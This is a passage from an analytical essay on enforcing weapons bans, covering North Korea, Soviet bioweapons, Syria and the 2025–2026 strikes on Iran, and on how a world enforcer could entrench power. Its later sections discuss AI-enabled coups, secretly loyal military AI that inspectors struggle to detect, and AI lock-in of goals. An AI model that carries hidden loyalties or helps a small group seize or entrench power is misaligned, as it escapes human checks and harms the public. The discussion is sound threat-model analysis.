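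The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, but North Korea tested five more bombs. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. In 2024 Russia used its veto to end the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

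The freeze stopped plutonium production for eight years, which is more than any later sanction or threat achieved. But it was limited because it covered only one route to the bomb and left another open.

### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making or keeping germs as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, could veto any action. Soon after signing, the Soviet leadership set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat and secretly expanded what became the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff.

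In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme kept growing for another decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British leaders pressed Moscow in private, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The mutual visits that followed soon lapsed, and outsiders never got into the military laboratories.

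This is the worst failure on the list, and force could hardly have prevented it, because no country was going to bomb a nuclear superpower. Inspectors might have helped, though a plant that grows anthrax for weapons looks a lot like one that makes vaccines. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect trade secrets and its own defensive research.

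Syria had not joined the treaty banning chemical weapons when its army fired rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin into suburbs of Damascus in August 2013, killing hundreds of people. UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes, then asked Congress to approve them. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and the Security Council endorsed it. Within a year, while the country's civil war continued, inspectors had supervised the removal or destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

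But Syria had not declared everything. In 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people. The United States, without UN authority, fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attack had come from. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigating team that had blamed Syria. A year later, the United States, Britain and France struck again after another chemical attack. The threat of force removed far more chemical weapons than the strikes did, and neither stopped their use. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors to look for any remaining chemical weapons.

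Israel also bombed a building in eastern Syria in 2007. The IAEA later concluded that it was very likely a secret nuclear reactor, and nobody has found evidence that Syria rebuilt it. Unlike Iraq, Syria had a single plant, apparently built with North Korean help, and the country was soon occupied with a civil war.

These cases all involve governments. The closest case to Bostrom's small groups is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult whose members made sarin in their own plant. In June 1994 they killed eight people with it in the town of Matsumoto, and the police were slow to connect the attack to the cult. The police planned raids for 22 March 1995. Because the cult expected them, it brought its next attack forward and released sarin in the Tokyo subway on 20 March, apparently to disrupt the investigation. Thirteen people died. Arrests then broke up the group.

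### Iran under the 2015 agreement

Iran has faced nearly every kind of enforcement. In 2002 an opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. From 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran stop enrichment, and it imposed sanctions when Iran refused. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, ruined about a thousand centrifuges. Assassins also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. Iran replaced the centrifuges and added thousands more.

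In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also agreed to give up about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and accept closer monitoring than any other state. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions. The deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

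The Iran nuclear deal also prevented permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained that Iran was in serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. A permanent member could veto that vote and so force the sanctions back. This "snapback" came closer to Baruch's demand than anything else since 1946.

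IAEA inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was within the deal's limits. President Donald Trump nonetheless withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored American sanctions, because he thought the deal was too weak and too short. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Weapons grade is about 90 per cent, but by the standard measure of enrichment work, reaching 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the effort needed to get there.

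### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to co-operate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* described the evidence behind that finding as clear proof of violations, but not of a current illicit programme. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. According to Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026), Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, while the IAEA saw no credible sign of a co-ordinated weapons programme.

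Neither the IAEA's board nor the Security Council had authorised an attack. The agency's director general reminded the board that member states had long condemned armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of international law. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran then turned against the agency as well as Israel. Tehran believed the inspectors' findings had prepared the way for the bombing.

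The campaign lasted 12 days, and American aircraft joined it on 22 June. It destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, an Iran International report (2025), gives an American institute's estimate that the attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. The campaign reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium far more than Stuxnet did.

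Iran lost its large enrichment plants in the attacks, but not its enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks began, nearly all of which inspectors had verified. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one weapon, so the stock would supply ten after further enrichment. Iran could do that enrichment in a small plant, which would be easier to hide than a large one.

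Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors were due to make their first visit on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant.

Iran suspended co-operation with the agency in July. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Britain, France and Germany meanwhile triggered the snapback, and the UN sanctions returned that month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. Removing the veto can formally restore sanctions but can't make an unwilling great power apply them. In November the agency's board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. Rauf (2025) judges in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the strikes were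 a major blow to the nuclear programme and to the system for verifying it.

### The war of 2026

By February 2026 the IAEA had satellite pictures of vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and the agency's director general advised on verification. The United States and Israel had meant their campaign eight months earlier to settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, but they attacked again on 28 February.

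This time the aims went well beyond enforcing a weapons ban. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump called on Iranians to overthrow their government. Such aims weaken the assurance that made Libya's disarmament possible, because a government gains nothing by complying if it expects its enemies to destroy it anyway.

The attacks damaged a heavy-water plant, the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, and a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. The head of the IAEA (2026) also reported that a drone strike in May had damaged electrical equipment at a nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and that the station had to use diesel generators. War over a nuclear programme can therefore endanger reactors in countries that have broken no rules.

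The war has killed thousands of people, including about 120 children who died when an American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on an AI-enabled targeting system. Palantir, which makes the system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. By November the war had also cost the United States $48.3 billion in military spending, by the Department of Defense's estimate, and caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record.

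A memorandum in June raised hopes that the war would end. It required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). That same month, Crissy (2026), in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans*, cited a CNN report that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the approaches to its stockpile. The ceasefire broke down in July. Satellite images that month showed repairs at two other sites, Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain, but none at the three bombed enrichment complexes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* had already identified the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild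 the centrifuge programme.

The next table compares what outsiders knew before the first strikes with what they know now.

| | Early June 2025 | Start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Enrichment plants** | Three known to be operating; a fourth declared on 12 June | Three destroyed or badly damaged; location and condition of the fourth unknown |
| **Uranium at up to 60 per cent** | 440.9 kg, nearly all verified | Unaccounted for; enough for ten bombs if it survived and Iran enriched it further |
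| **Centrifuges** | Nearly 22,000 at the sites later bombed; number elsewhere unknown | Those at the bombed sites out of action; number elsewhere still unknown |
| **Inspections** | Access to all declared nuclear sites | Only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter |

Much of Iran's uranium probably survived. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged this likely in late 2025 and noted that Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment. The IAEA can't confirm either point. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) describes a near-total loss of monitoring and lists Isfahan, Fordow, Natanz and Pickaxe Mountain as places where the material may be buried.

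At the IAEA's board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". According to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran replied that it has no solid guarantee that what inspectors learn "would not be used for further attacks". At the time, Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's objection is a clear example of Coe and Vaynman's security requirement. But a government that wanted to hide material for a bomb would give the same reply, so the reply is weak evidence of Iran's plans.

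Supporters of the strikes can fairly claim that Iran has lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, and there is no public evidence that it has built a bomb. But inspectors no longer know where nearly all the dangerous uranium is, as they did in early June 2025. It is too early to judge whether the strikes were worthwhile, because that depends on what Iran would have done without them and what it does next.

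### What the statistics can and cannot show

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They found that states were more likely to do so when the two had recently fought, when their foreign policies diverged and when the target was highly autocratic. Their later article, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), found that attacks have sometimes delayed a nuclear programme.

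States don't choose their targets at random, which makes the effect of a strike hard to estimate. Hostile, autocratic states are probably also the most determined to get a bomb, so the programmes that were attacked might have advanced further than others anyway. That would make strikes look less effective than they are. But attackers also avoid countries that can hit back hard, as the United States did with North Korea in 1994, so the record leaves out the cases where a strike would have gone worst.

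The sample is also very small. If we count three peacetime campaigns, against Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, and score only Syria as a lasting success, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent.

There are many more cases of sanctions. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott examined 115 uses of sanctions for various purposes since 1914 and counted 40, or about 35 per cent, as successes. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on both how far the target gave way and how much the sanctions contributed, and called it a success if the product of the two scores was at least 9. A larger edition in 2007 again put the success rate at about a third.

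Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went back over the 40 successes and accepted only five.

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| **Force, direct or indirect, decided the outcome** | 18 |
| **The target never gave in** | 8 |
| **Not a case of economic sanctions** | 6 |
| **Too unclear to judge** | 3 |
| **Success for sanctions** | 5 |

Five out of 115 is about 4 per cent. Most of the gap arises because the two studies measured different things. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can replace force, so he gave them no credit where force settled the matter. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions contributed to the result, which they often do alongside threats and diplomacy. Iraq's disarmament after 1991 illustrates the difference, because inspectors relied on the sanctions, but the sanctions followed a crushing military defeat. Pape's test is more relevant for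 anyone hoping to avoid violence, but it is harsh because governments tend to use sanctions on problems that easier measures have failed to solve.

More seriously, both counts omit threats that worked, because those threats never had to be carried out. In a hypothetical case, 20 governments want a bomb, and the threat of sanctions dissuades 18 of them from starting. The other two go ahead, suffer sanctions and finish their bombs anyway. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will find two failures and no successes, although the policy prevented 18 of the 20 programmes.

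Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that American laws passed in the late 1970s made it credible that the United States would punish states seeking nuclear weapons. Using worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, he finds that sanctions since then have failed to halt programmes already under way, but that states dependent on the United States became less likely to start one. Most governments that still tried were isolated and had little to lose. He also examines South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection and gave up secret programmes under American pressure.

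His method partly solves the problem because it includes countries that never faced sanctions. But it can't fully separate the effect of the threat of sanctions from the effects of other changes in the same period. Nuclear suppliers tightened their export rules in the 1970s, and many more states joined the NPT. A state that depends on American trade also usually has an American security guarantee, which gives it less need for a bomb.

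In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Enforcement may explain part of that difference, but so may alliances, the cost of a bomb and most governments' lack of interest in having one. Strikes could also have deterred states that saw Osirak bombed, or encouraged states that compared Gaddafi's fate with North Korea's to seek a bomb. Such effects are hard to detect because governments rarely publish their reasons for deciding against a bomb and have even more cause to keep their reasons for seeking one secret.

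## How an enforcer can centralise and entrench power

No government has yet been able to make every other state obey a weapons ban, or even make them all impose sanctions on states that break one. An enforcer strong enough to do so would have to centralise power, putting decisions and force in fewer hands. Those who held that power could then entrench themselves, becoming hard or impossible to remove or correct.

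People who fear that an enforcer could centralise and entrench power give four reasons. Bad people may take over the enforcer, its collapse may ruin everybody, its rule may never end, and machines may replace the soldiers and officials who might have disobeyed it. It helps to distinguish these because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, replacing the enforcer's leaders every few years makes it harder for one tyrant to stay in power but gives more people the chance to become one.

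### Who would want the job

The Foresight Institute worries that great power attracts people who would abuse it, which is an example of adverse selection. Suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 would abuse the enforcer's power, and that half of them compete for the top job, compared with 1 in 100 of everyone else. Five abusers then compete with about ten other people. If the selectors can't tell them apart, a third of the leaders they choose will be abusers, and the chance of getting ten decent leaders in a row is under 2 per cent. Choosing the ten by lot from the whole population would raise that chance to 90 per cent.

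Those numbers are invented, and the real evidence on who seeks public jobs is mixed. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) had Indian students roll dice in private and paid them according to the scores they reported. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in Denmark and found the opposite. One plausible reason is that a dishonest official can make much less money in Denmark than in India. If so, whether a job attracts dishonest people depends on what they could gain from it, and they could gain a great deal from joining a force that could enter any laboratory in the world.

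The danger would remain even if the enforcer's leaders were decent. Foresight Institute gives the example of Google, whose employees meant no harm but let the company gather vast amounts of private information in one place. A foreign state hacked Google, and the US government demanded its customers' data. An agency with records on every biology laboratory would be just as tempting a target.

The usual proposal for limiting this risk is to give the enforcer a narrow mandate. The IAEA's inspectors can count uranium, but they have no soldiers and can't arrest anyone, so a would-be tyrant would gain little by taking over the agency. They also couldn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. A narrow mandate works best for something like uranium, which inspectors can monitor without watching everyone. The mandate also has to stay narrow, and the people who interpret it may benefit from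 widening it.

### One failure for everybody

In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that a world government could destroy itself even if nobody in it were malicious. He imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if it ever turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. Hanson thinks governments face the same problem, and by suicide he means any misjudgement or refusal to listen to reason that ends in ruin, as well as a deliberate wish to die. When one of many powers destroys itself, others can take its place, but a world government would have no replacement. Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long future, and Hanson's tentative best guess is that this is the largest obstacle humanity still has to get past.

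Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that institutions slow down mood swings, since a new mood has to last for years before it controls a legislature. One of them assumed that a world government would destroy itself at the rate individual people die by suicide, 13.42 per 100,000 a year. At that rate, it would have a 98.7 per cent chance of surviving a century but only a 26 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. Nobody knows whether the rate for governments is close to that. Another reader replied that war between states is the main cause of mass suicide, so abolishing separate states should reduce the risk.

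Either side could be right, depending on how often the ruin of one power spreads to the rest. Suppose the world is ruled either by one government or by nine separate powers (the number of states that now have nuclear weapons), and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining itself every year.

| Invented arrangement | Yearly chance that everyone is ruined | Chance of avoiding this for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
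| **One world government** | 0.1% | 37% |
| **Nine powers, 1% of ruins spread to everyone** | 0.009% | 91% |
| **Nine powers, 10% spread** | 0.09% | 41% |
| **Nine powers, 50% spread** | 0.45% | 1% |

Having nine powers is safer than having one only if fewer than one in nine cases of a power's ruin spread to the others, and the table leaves out wars between the powers. Hanson's argument is therefore persuasive about failures that stay local, such as a disastrous economic policy. It is much weaker for the dangers that make people want a strong enforcer, such as an engineered pandemic, which would spread beyond the country that released it.

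Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom, he writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. This is a fair challenge to people who treat the trend as obvious, though little can be inferred about future pathogens from figures on past weapons. Hanson also criticises Bostrom for looking for new benefits of governance but not new harms, and he warns that extreme cases make bad law. That warning also applies to the extreme case of a suicidal world government, and Hanson accepts that weighing one unlikely extreme against another may be very hard.

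Having no government can also be terrible. In IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, James Hughes argues that even the worst of Stalin's rule affected the average person less than living without a government does in Somalia. His claim is debatable, since famine under Stalin killed millions. But even if Hughes is right, other countries could take in Somali refugees and send food. If a world government collapsed, there would be no other countries to help.

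### Rule without end

A single world government would make most large risks easier to handle, according to the essay *Singleton*, but a stable tyranny backed by mass surveillance would itself be a catastrophe. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) considered how likely such a tyranny is. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan argues that only a small part of this brutality was necessary to keep them in power, and that most of it served to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers.

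The main totalitarian regimes didn't last long. Nazi Germany fell after twelve years, when it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao. Caplan concludes that how long such regimes last depends mainly on succession, because a new leader may not share the founder's aims. He also explained in Econlib (2005) that, as long as freer countries exist, rulers must either expose possible successors to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind their rivals. A world government wouldn't face this choice, because it would have no rivals.

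Succession is a serious obstacle over long periods. If a new leader takes over every 20 years, a thousand-year tyranny needs about 50 successions. Even if each new leader had a 95 per cent chance of keeping to the founder's aims, the chance that all 50 would do so is under 8 per cent.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admitted that the figures involve guesswork, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thinks depends on having other countries. In Econlib (2008) he warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for creating a world government, but added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

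North Korea is an awkward case for Caplan. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948, longer than the communists ruled Russia, and has passed power from father to son twice. The regime has survived beside a much richer and freer South Korea by stopping its people from leaving and from learning much about the outside world. It has also fallen far behind economically, as he would predict, and depends on help from China and Russia. A totalitarian state can evidently solve the succession problem without any new technology, at least for three generations.

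Other countries also limit tyranny by giving people somewhere to go. The Cato Institute points out that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet". About 2.7 million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, which hurt the regime and let those who left start new lives.

Artificial intelligence might remove the problem of succession. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that people age, change their minds and pass on their aims imperfectly, but software doesn't have to. An institution could store many exact copies of the AI system that runs it, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. If circumstances changed, it could consult the original version about how to apply the old goals. They conclude that such an institution, if it already dominated the world militarily and economically, could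 pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Their conclusion depends on several large assumptions: that the AI matches people at every relevant task, that it pursues the goals its makers intended, and that no rival is strong enough to interfere. Exact copying would also preserve any mistake in the original. Holden Karnofsky, who used the idea of lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*.

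Some writers expect a global tyranny to fail through incompetence. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls it "a tall order" for a regime to dominate much of the world and then eliminate competition, resistance and social change. AEI's *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025) argues that surveillance states suppress familiar threats but adapt badly to new ones. Hanson's *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, says a world government of any existing type would probably not last long. He worries more about a competent one, which might use futarchy, a system he proposed in which people choose goals and betting markets determine the policies to reach them.

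A world government too incompetent to last would probably also be too incompetent to intercept 99.8 per cent of attacks, the job people created it to do. One competent enough to do that job would be much better placed to stay in power.

Refusing to create a strong enforcer might not protect liberty either. If nobody prevents an attack that kills millions, a frightened public may accept emergency rule far harsher than anything it would have agreed to beforehand, much as Bostrom expects after the loss of a few cities. A limited enforcer that prevented the attack would then have saved both lives and freedom. This is a good argument for modest measures that work, such as screening DNA orders, but a poor one for total surveillance, which would be certain to take away freedom before any attack happened.

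### Orders that people refuse

Every ruler so far has needed other people to carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which this restrains a government. It can't treat its police and soldiers, or the population they come from, too badly, because the police and soldiers could overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

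Such refusals have changed history. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 protesters march, and East Germany's leadership fell within weeks. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and a coup by hardliners collapsed. Hanson's suicidal government also has a precedent. In March 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges, factories and power stations, but his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials obstructed the order.

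One person's refusal to use force is often not enough to prevent it. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him, and other units carried out the massacre.

Machines could remove this restraint. Foresight Institute describes human disobedience as friction and expects governments to deploy automatic enforcement before anybody knows how to build such friction into it. Machines also tend to come in identical copies, which lowers the chance that at least one will refuse an order. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 commanders, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing it. The chance that at least one refuses is 88 per cent. If 20 copies of the same software replace them, also with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, all will obey or all will refuse, so the chance of any refusal falls to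 10 per cent.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways in which a small group could exploit this. Leaders could openly make military and government AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them secret loyalties that inspectors would struggle to detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup and do work that used to need thousands of willing helpers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that foreign enemies could take over an automated army by cyberattack, and that officeholders could use one to escape the limits on their own power, in a "self-coup".

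However, human soldiers do not reliably protect the constitution. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempted coups, about half of them successful, and soldiers took part in most. A machine that always refused illegal orders would be safer than a conscript who might obey out of fear, and identical copies would be an advantage because all 20 would refuse. But if the copies were corrupted, none would refuse, whereas a human army with a corrupt commander may still contain some honest officers. The danger therefore lies less in automation itself than in who writes the machines' instructions and whether anyone else can check them.

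Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody attempts a coup. Governments have educated their citizens and granted them rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, governments will have less to lose by ignoring everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. They also think the result could look attractive for a long time, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

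The comparison with oil states supports only part of this forecast. Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil and kept it afterwards, so income that doesn't depend on citizens doesn't necessarily destroy existing institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Strikes, elections and financial crises could interrupt that progress. But a government whose machines could predict and break up protests would be less exposed to such interruptions, and how well machines can do that is partly an empirical question.

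### Surveillance and emergency powers in practice

The American telephone records programme is a good test of whether narrow mandates stay narrow. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism case. From 2006 a secret court accepted that this covered nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) stored them for five years, and the court renewed its permission about every 90 days. The records listed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

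Analysts could start a search only from a number they had reason to link to terrorism, and in 2012 they used about 300 such numbers. But they could follow the calls outwards for three steps. If each telephone had 75 contacts and none overlapped, one search could reach about 428,000 numbers, and 300 searches could reach 128 million. Real contacts overlap a great deal, so these figures are upper limits, but the seemingly strict rule still gave analysts access to the records of many innocent people.

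Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the programme to the public in 2013, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then investigated it. *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the chairman's statement to Congress, describes the board as an independent agency within the executive branch. The board could read classified files and question intelligence officials. In January 2014 it reported that the programme had no viable legal foundation and only limited value. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had "made a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *A watchdog agency couldn’t find one instance where NSA phone spying*. Two of the five members dissented, and their statements appear with the report on Free Government Information.

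The board's first recommendation was to end the programme. Common Dreams (2015) reported that the board's own review a year later listed that recommendation as "not implemented". In June 2015 Congress passed a law to end the bulk collection, which stopped that November, nearly two years after the board had found it unlawful and of little use.

Officials can misuse surveillance powers without a tyrant taking over, as happened at the NSA. The agency's inspector general told Congress in 2013 of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused its surveillance systems, several of them to spy on lovers. That is very few for such a large organisation, though it includes only people who were caught. The more serious failure had official approval. Lawyers and judges secretly stretched a law to allow a surveillance programme, which continued after the evidence had stopped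 supporting it. A leak, an independent board and an elected legislature eventually corrected the mistake, but an entrenched world enforcer might allow none of the three.

There are far more cases of emergency rule. About nine in ten constitutions let the government take special powers in an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, compared countries to see whether these powers help them cope with natural disasters. They found that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in disasters of similar severity. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Basic rights also suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier.

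Lührmann and Rooney (2021), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75 per cent more likely under a state of emergency. If the usual chance of decline were 4 per cent a year, it would rise to 7 per cent, and most emergencies would still end without a decline. Neither study can fully separate the effects of emergency powers from those of the circumstances in which they are used. A crisis may damage democracy by itself, and a leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency.

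In the worst cases, emergency powers last for decades. Egypt's government declared an emergency after President Anwar Sadat's assassination in 1981 and kept it in force until 2012. Democracies can also make temporary powers permanent. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of 2015 and ended it within two years, but first wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. These cases support the warning that a catastrophe could bring harsh rule. They also count against any plan that relies on an enforcer giving up its extra powers once the danger has passed.

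China offers the best evidence on whether surveillance technology helps a government stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined almost three million government purchasing contracts with news data on about 9,000 episodes of unrest. After unrest in an area, its public security agencies bought more facial recognition technology. To test whether the purchases reduced later unrest, the study used weather, which makes protest more or less likely for reasons unrelated to policing. Weather that usually increased protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

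The firms that won these contracts then produced more new software, for commercial customers as well as the state. So spending on repression also funded innovation, which could in turn make repression more effective. This is evidence against the claim that surveillance states always stagnate, at least in this industry. But the study covers only a few years in a country whose government was already firmly in control, so it can't show how much longer that government will stay in power because of the cameras. Places that bought cameras may also have strengthened their police in other ways.

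Until recently, governments collected much more information than they could analyse. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that when the NSA was pressed to justify billions of dollars of spending, it could point only to one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. He argues that language models have removed this limit on analysis because they can combine and interpret records in real time. After interviewing police, former intelligence agents and people in AI companies, he concludes that mass surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets.

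Ball imagines the US government using fake online personas, facial recognition and networks of number-plate cameras to break up protests before they start. He says this has not happened, but that all the technology is already in widespread use. His article is good evidence that governments now have the means to do this. If he is right, a shortage of analysts no longer protects people as it did in Snowden's time, and they depend more on the law for protection.

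### The veto and the five nuclear powers

Two treaties already entrench the privileges of the same five states. The UN Charter has given the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto since 1945. Amending the Charter requires the approval of two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members, so any one of them can block the abolition of the veto. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only these five as nuclear-weapon states, because only they had tested a bomb before 1967, and each of them can block amendments to that treaty too.

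The five states have kept both privileges. India, Germany, Japan and Brazil have campaigned for permanent seats for decades without success. In 1995 the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely, giving up the leverage of a future renewal date. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed, despite their promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

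The privileges probably also helped the system survive. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Japan, Germany and Italy all left it in the 1930s. No permanent member has left the UN, and the veto gives each a strong reason to stay. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, gives the nuclear powers no special rights and bans nuclear weapons for every member. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

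That comparison suggests that powerful states will accept a rule only if it favours them, and that this advantage may then be permanent, but it rests on very few cases. Fear of nuclear war might have kept the great powers talking even without the veto, and the veto has often stopped the UN from acting against the worst offenders. The five powers are also rivals, so their privilege has never amounted to joint rule over everyone else. An enforcer with similarly permanent privileges but no equals would be much freer to abuse them.

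### Why the record can't give a probability

The record shows fairly firmly that officials stretch their mandates, that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, and that privileges can last for generations when abolishing them requires their holders' consent. Outright seizures of power are common in some countries and rare in others. The record can't be used to estimate how likely a world enforcer is to become a permanent tyranny, because there has never been a world enforcer. Every regime in the record had neighbours that could defeat it, trade with it or take in its refugees.

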